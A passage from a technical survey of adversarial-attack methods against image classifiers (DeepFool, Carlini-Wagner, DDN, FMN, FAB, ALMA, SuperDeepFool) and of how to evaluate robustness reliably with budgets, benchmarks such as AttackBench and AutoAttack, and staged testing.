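or about 5 points. If the exact attack can cover 500 images, the threshold falls to 2.2 points, and with 1,000 images it falls to 1.5.

DeepFool's average inflation in the main tests by Croce and colleagues was above 5 points on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, where it was 8.1 points, an exact attack run on only 38 images would match DeepFool run on an unlimited number, and on MNIST three images would be enough.

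In practice, the stronger attack inflates the result too. The next table applies the formula to the average inflation of DeepFool and of Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 steps, treating the lowest accuracy from any attack as the truth and using the sampling error at 50 per cent. The entries are typical errors in percentage points:

| Data | DeepFool, 10,000 images | Carlini-Wagner, 100 images | Carlini-Wagner, 500 images | Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 images |
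|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs | 6.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 31.4 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 |

These figures are rough, because the inflation varies between networks and distances and the true accuracy may be lower than any attack found. On CIFAR-10, testing 100 images with Carlini-Wagner gives a better estimate than testing 10,000 with DeepFool, and adding more images keeps improving the Carlini-Wagner estimate. On MNIST, testing a hundred times as many images reduces Carlini-Wagner's error by less than one percentage point, and an evaluator with extra time would gain far more from trying a different attack.

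DeepFool can be the better choice when it overestimates robustness only slightly. On the four small CIFAR-10 networks whose training made their robustness easier to prove, it averaged 3.0 points above the lowest result from any attack, compared with 1.6 for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool would have a typical error of about 3 points on 10,000 images, while Carlini-Wagner's could be about 5 points on 100 images. With 500 images, Carlini-Wagner would be about as accurate as DeepFool or slightly more so.

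An evaluator can estimate how much DeepFool inflates robust accuracy by running both attacks on a random subset of the images, and can then correct for it. Suppose DeepFool runs on 10,000 images and Carlini-Wagner on a random 100 of them, and Carlini-Wagner succeeds within ε on 8 of the 100 where DeepFool fails. Subtracting 8 points from DeepFool's robust accuracy on the full set gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.8 points, compared with 5 for Carlini-Wagner on the 100 images alone. Carlini-Wagner alone would need about 325 images to reach 2.8 points. The correction does not account for adversarial examples that both attacks miss.

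A confidence interval for robust accuracy does not account for adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, at ε = 0.3, DeepFool gives a robust accuracy of 33.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 29.7 to 37.9. The best attacks reduced accuracy on the same images to 21.6 per cent, far below that interval. Testing 10,000 images would narrow the interval to less than a percentage point either side of DeepFool's figure, making it even more misleading.

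The upper end of the confidence interval is still useful, because a weak attack can only make the measured robust accuracy too high. If DeepFool leaves 5 per cent of 10,000 images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is unlikely to be above 5.4 per cent, and the evaluator can reject the network without running a slower attack. A high figure from DeepFool does not show that the network is robust, because a stronger attack might lower it.

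### Running fewer steps

Experiments by Galloway and colleagues show how running an attack for too few steps can make a network seem more robust than it is. They compared full-precision networks on MNIST with binarised networks, which store most weights and activations as +1 or −1 to save memory and computation. After 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner, the most accurate full-precision network classified 1.8 per cent of images correctly. The largest binarised network classified 22 per cent correctly, or 29 per cent with adversarial training.

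Adversarial training seemed to help the binarised networks considerably when the attack ran for 10 to 100 steps. At 1,000 steps the benefit disappeared, and accuracy was 19 per cent with or without adversarial training. Sampling error cannot explain the change, since a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have precisely measured an advantage that came from stopping the attack early.

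Another of their networks chose the weights in one layer at random on each forward pass. Its accuracy fell from 71 per cent after 100 attack steps to 38 per cent after 1,000, and the true figure may be lower. Each step computes a gradient for a slightly different network, so the steps partly cancel out. For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over the randomness and checking that the attack succeeds when the random values are fixed.

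Galloway and colleagues report that running the attacks to 1,000 steps took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, and conclude that the attack takes an adversary substantial effort. But most of that time went to attacking every test image with every target class, which required 90,000 searches. An adversary with one image and one target class would need to run only one search.

Some recent work still uses very short runs. Zarras and colleagues limited Carlini-Wagner to 10 iterations and DeepFool to 100 to balance attack strength and computational efficiency. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner reduced the accuracy of VGG11, a deep convolutional network, by only 2 percentage points, while DeepFool reduced it by 93. The short run is a more likely explanation for VGG11's resistance to Carlini-Wagner than the network's depth, which is the explanation they give. The ranking of the networks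 also changed with the attack, with a simple convolutional network losing the most accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and the least under DeepFool.

Neither attack has a fixed distance limit, so either should fool the model on almost every image if it runs properly. The remaining accuracy mostly shows how often the search failed. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbations instead of the success rate. Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that fixed settings may have kept some attacks from reaching full strength. They ran each attack five times and averaged the results. Repeating a short run measures how consistent it is, but cannot show whether a longer run would succeed.

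An attack can also use too many steps. When Croce and colleagues raised Carlini-Wagner's step limit tenfold, its average inflation fell by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Testing ten times as many images instead would have cut the sampling margin from 4.4 points to 1.4.

### Checking whether the attack has run long enough

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that the number of steps needed for an evaluation differs substantially between attacks and between defences. A step count that is enough for an ordinary network may therefore be too low for a defended one.

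Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations on at least a few inputs, and running the attack until the curve levels off. A few inputs can show that an attack needs more steps, but they are weak evidence that it has run long enough. If doubling the steps changes the result for none of 10 random images, the share of all images whose result would change could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 images, the limit falls to 3 per cent. A check on 100 images is feasible even when the full test is not, and it can use the same subset that measures DeepFool's inflation.

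Running an attack from many starting points can find adversarial examples that extra steps from one starting point miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent, which would suggest the attack had converged. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and lowered accuracy to 52.9 per cent. This took up to 100,000 gradient evaluations per image, about as many as a full Carlini-Wagner search, and he tested a subset of 1,000 images.

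A result measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points, so if the 57.2 per cent came from the full test set, sampling error could account for part of the 4.3-point drop. Running the shorter attack on the same 1,000 images would have shown how much the restarts contributed.

An evaluator can also divide the iterations unevenly between images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every image the same number is unreasonable, because some images are much harder to fool than others. Its attack gives the hardest images lower priority, so that a limited number of iterations can fool as many images as possible. An image may then count as robust only because the attack dropped it early. Running a longer attack on a random sample of the dropped images would show how often that happens.

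## Faster attacks and cheaper evaluation procedures

Later minimum-norm attacks avoid the repeated runs that make the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. Most adjust the balance between distance and misclassification at every step of a single run, and find perturbations of similar or smaller size with 100 to 1,000 gradients, compared with up to 90,000 for Carlini-Wagner. SuperDeepFool, which adds a correction to DeepFool, averages 25 gradients on one CIFAR-10 network. Evaluators can save more time by running a fast attack on every image and a slower one only on the images where the fast one fails.

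### A distance limit that moves at every step

The best value of c varies widely between images. When Rony ran Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, the best values found ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Rony's attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no c. It takes the direction of the perturbation from the gradient and sets the length separately, based on whether the current point fools the classifier.

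Write δ for the perturbation, ε for its current length limit and J for the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the correct label becomes less likely. DDN starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1, then repeats four steps:

1. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current point fools the classifier, or by 1.05 if it does not.
2. Take a step of length α along the gradient: v = δ + α∇J / ‖∇J‖.
3. Rescale the result to length ε: δ = εv / ‖v‖.
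4. Clip the pixel values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, and DDN returns the closest adversarial example it has found. The factor of 0.95 can shrink the limit from 1 to about 0.006 over 100 steps, small enough to round to a change of one level in one pixel value.

Cross-entropy did poorly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, but it does no harm here, because DDN uses only the gradient's direction.

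In the two-coordinate example, where f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² − 1 and the attack starts at (0, 0.1), the first step has length 1.05 and crosses the boundary. The next five steps shorten the perturbation to 0.998, 0.948, 0.900, 0.855 and 0.812, while its direction turns from 11 to 52 degrees. The seventh shortens it to 0.772, which is too short to reach the boundary because the true minimum is 0.784. After that, the limit on the perturbation's length alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of steps lowers it by 0.25 per cent, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. After 34 steps, the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary is within 0.2 per cent of the minimum. Gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner objective took 304 steps to cross the boundary, even with a suitable c.

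Rony compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card:

| Data | Attack | Gradients per image | Median L2 distance | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 1.41 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.45 | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 98 | 2.29 | Not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 0.145 | 30 minutes |
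| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.133 | 4.7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 25 | 0.150 | Not measured |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 0.398 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 41 | 0.266 | Not measured |

DDN was 200 to 570 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner and found shorter perturbations on two of the three datasets. A shortened Carlini-Wagner run did not match these results. With c fixed and a limit of 100 steps, its median perturbation length on ImageNet was 0.96, even after Rony tuned its settings for the dataset.

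DeepFool had the lowest median perturbation on ImageNet, although it failed on 1.5 per cent of the images. But its performance depends heavily on the network. On an undefended WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, its median perturbation was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 38.3 per cent under DeepFool and 0.2 per cent under Carlini-Wagner.

DDN works only in L2, but Pintor and colleagues adapted it to L0, L1 and L-infinity in their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). DDN always rescales the perturbation to the exact size limit, which makes it hard to explore directions in the other norms. FMN shortens the perturbation only when it exceeds the limit. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the difference between logits, and changes the limit by smaller amounts as the run goes on.

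FMN needs no starting value for ε. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the logits by the length of the gradient, as DeepFool does. In the example, its first value of ε would be 0.971, the length of DeepFool's only step.

### Pulling back towards the image, or updating the penalty

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but adds a pull towards the original image. At each step it projects two points onto the linearised boundary: the current point x and the original x₀. The next point is a weighted average,

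(1 − a) × projection of x + a × projection of x₀.

The weight a is the distance from the current point x to the linearised boundary, divided by the sum of the distances from x and x₀, up to a fixed maximum. It is small when x is close to the boundary, because the approximation is reliable near x and may be poor near x₀. The projection also keeps pixel values within their limits, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards.

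Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. Without the small overshoot that FAB normally adds, its first step in the example is the same as DeepFool's, with length 0.971. It then moves back to a distance of 0.874 from the original, computes a second gradient and reaches a new adversarial example at distance 0.928. Further rounds follow the boundary towards closer points, and three extra forward passes refine the best one at the end.

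FAB has no penalty constant, and multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change its result. But each iteration can require a lot of computation. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, although choosing the nearest boundary requires a gradient for every class. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues counted 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image for one implementation of FAB.

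ALMA, the attack introduced in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run. It raises the weight after a step that leaves the label unchanged and lowers it after one that fools the classifier. In theory, the weight approaches the value at which the distance and penalty terms balance at the closest boundary point. With squared distance in the objective, this value is 0.867 in the example, the threshold that Carlini-Wagner took nine runs to narrow down.

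Changing the weight this often can make the search unstable, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST image, the averaging reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. If ALMA has found no adversarial example after a set number of steps and the loss has barely improved, it makes the penalty steeper.

ALMA can minimise measures other than the usual norms, including one based on perceived colour differences. DDN and FAB can't easily do this because they depend on projections designed for particular norms.

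### One projection after DeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects DeepFool's main geometric error, a perturbation that meets the boundary at the wrong angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first run DeepFool until the label changes. They then compute the gradient at the point it reached, which approximates the boundary's normal, and project the whole perturbation r onto that direction:

r ← (r·∇f(x₀ + r) / ‖∇f(x₀ + r)‖²) ∇f(x₀ + r).

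If the projected point has the original label, DeepFool starts again from there; otherwise, it stops. With more than two classes, f is the difference between the logits of the new and original labels.

In the example, DeepFool stops at (0.952, 0.290) with r = (0.952, 0.190). The correction works as follows:

1. The gradient at that point is (1, 0.581), and its squared length is 1.337.
2. The product r·∇f is 0.952 + 0.190 × 0.581 = 1.062.
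3. The new perturbation is (1.062 / 1.337) × (1, 0.581) = (0.795, 0.461), with length 0.919.
4. The new point is (0.795, 0.561), where the score is 0.795 + 0.315 − 1 = 0.110.

The score is still positive, so SuperDeepFool stops. One extra gradient has shortened the perturbation from 0.971 to 0.919 and turned it from 11 to 30 degrees, well short of the ideal 56. A line search finds the boundary at 0.841 along the new direction, compared with 0.938 along DeepFool's.

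A projection can never lengthen the perturbation r, because it multiplies r's length by the cosine of the angle between r and the gradient. On a small CIFAR-10 network, running DeepFool all the way to the boundary and then projecting once worked best, with a median distance of 0.10. Projecting once after each DeepFool step gave 0.13, and projecting three times after each step gave 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

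They compared SuperDeepFool with the other attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the MNIST network trained with interval bound propagation that had defeated Carlini-Wagner. Each cell gives the number of gradients, followed by the median L2 distance:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Robust MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100; 0.13 | 1,000; 0.17 | 1,000; 1.46 |
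| FMN | 100; 0.11 | 1,000; 0.10 | 1,000; 1.34 |
| FAB | 100; 0.11 | 900; 0.10 | 10,000; 3.34 |
| ALMA | 100; 0.10 | 100; 0.10 | 1,000; 1.26 |
| SuperDeepFool | 25; 0.09 | 37; 0.09 | 52; 1.37 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds and the four other attacks took 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. The newer attacks are close enough in speed that perturbation size usually matters more when choosing between them.

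Fixing the number of steps in advance can be risky, as results on the robust MNIST network show. Cutting FMN from 1,000 steps to 100 lowered its fooling rate from 89 to 68 per cent, and the same cut quadrupled ALMA's median distance. SuperDeepFool, which doesn't require choosing a number of steps, fooled the network on every image. ALMA found shorter perturbations but used about 20 times as many gradients.

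A targeted version of SuperDeepFool failed on 1.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, and there is no proof that the complete algorithm converges. The comparison also comes from the attack's developers, and the largest independent benchmark did not include SuperDeepFool.

### Giving every attack the same budget

New attacks nearly always win the comparisons in the papers that introduce them, partly because each paper uses its own choice of networks, settings and number of passes. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, tests every attack on the same networks, with a query budget of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

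The benchmark counts passes with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack uses up its budget, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack cannot progress further. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found at any point in the run, since some implementations return their last point instead of their best.

Most implementations of Carlini-Wagner would exceed this budget while still on their first value of c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit its whole search within 2,000 passes. The attack's benchmark score is for this shortened version.

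The ranking uses an optimality score, which compares each attack with the best distance that any attack found for each image. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, and A* the same area for the combined best distances. If ρ is the accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the distance at which the combined curve reaches zero, then

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

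The five images from the first section have best distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Accuracy without an attack is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.1, so ρε₀ is 0.88. The area under the curve is the average distance, 0.48. An attack that finds a distance of 0.6 instead of 0.4 for the third image has an area of 0.52 and scores (0.88 − 0.52) / (0.88 − 0.48) = 90%.

The score depends on the hardest image as well as the attack. If the last distance were 11 instead of 1.1, the same mistake on the third image would give a score of 99 per cent. A score of 100 per cent does not guarantee that the attack found the true minimum, because every attack may have missed it.

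Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and five networks. These are the L2 scores for one implementation of each attack, as percentages:

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
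| FMN, Adversarial Library | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Library | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA, Adversarial Library | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB, Adversarial Library | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

DDN ranked first among L2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rony, who devised DDN, and Pintor, who led the work on FMN, co-authored the benchmark, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun the tests.

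On the undefended network, the shortened Carlini-Wagner attack scored only two points below DDN, so most of the usual 90,000 steps are unnecessary on an ordinary network. The gap grew to 30 points on the network with a certified defence.

FAB and DeepFool nearly always fooled the network with obfuscated gradients, but scored about 1 per cent because their perturbations were far too large. Both attacks use the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary is, and obfuscating the gradients makes those estimates unreliable.

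The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. Foolbox's version of FMN averaged 53.9 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the version in the table. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) version of DeepFool made about five times as many backward passes as Foolbox's but scored 32.3 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for Foolbox's.

On the same undefended network, DeepFool took 297 seconds in ART and 21 seconds in Foolbox, a factor of 14. The benchmark's summary gives 318 and 21 seconds, but those times come from different networks. Foolbox's average of 255 passes is high mainly because of the certified network, where it made 997 backward passes, compared with between 50 and 90 on the other four. DeepFool failed on 7 per cent of the images on the certified network, enough for nearly every batch of 128 to contain a failure, so difficult images probably kept whole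 batches running.

AttackBench has an online leaderboard that accepts new attacks without rerunning the old ones. The published ranking is provisional, because if a new attack finds shorter perturbations, the best distances improve and the scores of earlier attacks can fall.

### What remains of the two older attacks

Later attacks reuse ideas from both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. FAB and SuperDeepFool are built around DeepFool's linear approximation, and FMN uses it to choose its first distance limit. FMN also uses the difference between logits that Carlini and Wagner preferred to cross-entropy, and ALMA uses a version of it that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

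DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner now have narrower uses as complete attacks. DeepFool can quickly show that a network is weak, but on many networks its distances are poor estimates of the minimum. Carlini-Wagner is still useful as a reference for older results and as an additional check, since it may find adversarial examples that other attacks miss. Neither should be the only attack in an evaluation. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the ones researchers normally use, which would include both of these.

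### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many evaluations avoid minimum-norm attacks altogether and measure robust accuracy at one distance. The standard tool for this is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes.
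- **Targeted APGD** aims at one wrong class after another, using a loss based on logits that does not depend on their scale.
- **FAB** searches for a minimal perturbation, which counts if it is within ε.
- **Square Attack** tries random square-shaped changes and needs only forward passes, so it can succeed when gradients are misleading.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. In the 2020 paper, some of the attacks failed badly on certain networks, but at least one always worked well. Similarly, in AttackBench, FAB scored about 1 per cent on the network with obfuscated gradients, while the original version of APGD scored 92.8 per cent.

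RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, uses AutoAttack. It tests networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at ε = 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and on 5,000 ImageNet images. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covers more than 120 defences and lists the best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure. The two figures can differ because an attack designed for one defence may succeed where AutoAttack fails. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

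Fixing ε makes results easy to compare but does not measure robustness at other distances. At the usual distance, ε = 8/255, PGD reduced both versions of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' ResNet-18, with and without max-pooling, to zero accuracy. At 2/255, AutoAttack left 17.2 per cent of images correctly classified with max-pooling and 1.1 per cent without, a difference that testing only at 8/255 would have missed.

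A fixed-budget attack can also estimate minimal distances if the evaluator searches over ε. Cinà and colleagues ran APGD ten times per image, dividing the 2,000 passes between the runs. In L2 on CIFAR-10, APGD matched DDN's average score of 92.9 per cent but took 709 seconds on its slowest network, compared with 278 for DDN.

Targeted APGD accounts for most of AutoAttack's computation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced it with SuperDeepFool and called the result AutoAttack++. If SuperDeepFool's perturbation was longer than ε, they shrank it to fit. They tested both versions on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 distance of 0.5:

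| Network | AutoAttack gradients | AutoAttack++ gradients | AutoAttack robust accuracy | AutoAttack++ robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1,259 | 600 | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| R2 | 1,469 | 668 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| R3 | 1,240 | 432 | 63.4% | 62.2% |
| R4 | 934 | 715 | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| R5 | 846 | 614 | 66.4% | 62.5% |
| R6 | 721 | 511 | 67.6% | 63.4% |

AutoAttack++ used 23 to 65 per cent fewer gradient computations than AutoAttack. On R4 it missed some adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, so replacing an attack can weaken the evaluation. On R5 and R6 it found about 4 percentage points more. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD fooled almost the same images in a test on 1,000, so the differences in accuracy are less convincing than the reduction in gradient computations.

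A safer version keeps all four original attacks and runs SuperDeepFool before them. The slower attacks can then skip every image on which SuperDeepFool fooled the model. This made AutoAttack up to twice as fast despite the extra attack, and the speedup grew with ε.

### Running the slow attack only on survivors

The same approach works with any two attacks. Suppose an evaluator wants robust accuracy at a distance ε. A cheap attack first runs on all N images. If it finds an adversarial example within ε, that image is not robust, and no further attack can change this. The slow attack then runs only on the rest. If a share s of the images survives the cheap attack, and the two attacks take t₁ and t₂ seconds per image, then

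total time = N × (t₁ + s × t₂).

Xu and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds per image for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 seconds for Carlini-Wagner. At those speeds, running Carlini-Wagner alone on 10,000 images takes 28.9 hours. Running DeepFool on all of them first takes 4,000 seconds. If DeepFool is enough for 60 per cent of the images, running Carlini-Wagner on the remaining 4,000 takes another 41,600 seconds, for a total of 12.7 hours.

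This saving doesn't make the evaluation less accurate. The final share of images counted as robust can't be higher than Carlini-Wagner alone would give, because an image has to survive both attacks to count. It may be lower, since DeepFool can succeed on images where Carlini-Wagner fails.

The cheap attack saves time whenever it settles more than t₁ / t₂ of the images, which is only 4 per cent here. How much it saves depends on ε. Applying the same timings to the share of images that survived DeepFool in the main CIFAR-10 test by Croce and colleagues gives:

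| ε | Images surviving DeepFool | Total time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 22.0 hours |
| 0.2 | 51.2% | 15.9 hours |
| 0.3 | 33.8% | 10.9 hours |
| 0.4 | 20.8% | 7.1 hours |

These totals assume that the slow attack takes the same time on every image. If it stops early on easy images, the images that survive the first attack will take longer than average, and the procedure will save less time. It also saves less time on robust networks, because more of their images survive the first attack.

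Staging saves no time when measuring the average minimal distance. In the two-coordinate example, DeepFool finds an adversarial example at distance 0.971, which is within the limit and therefore enough for measuring robust accuracy at ε = 1. But that distance is 24 per cent longer than the true minimum, so it would inflate an average. The slow attack therefore has to run on every image, and adding DeepFool would only raise the total from 28.9 hours to 30.

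The median is easier to estimate because it is the distance at which half the images remain robust. An evaluator can run a staged test at one value of ε, check whether more or fewer than half the images remain robust, and try another value. If an attack succeeds on an image at one distance, the evaluator does not need to test that image at larger distances.

The faster attack can still help with exact distances if the second attack starts from its result, as FMN can. Given an adversarial example, FMN first runs a ten-step binary search along the line back to the original image to find a point near the boundary, then uses its remaining passes to look for an adversarial example closer to the original. Pintor and colleagues report that starting this way can greatly speed up convergence.
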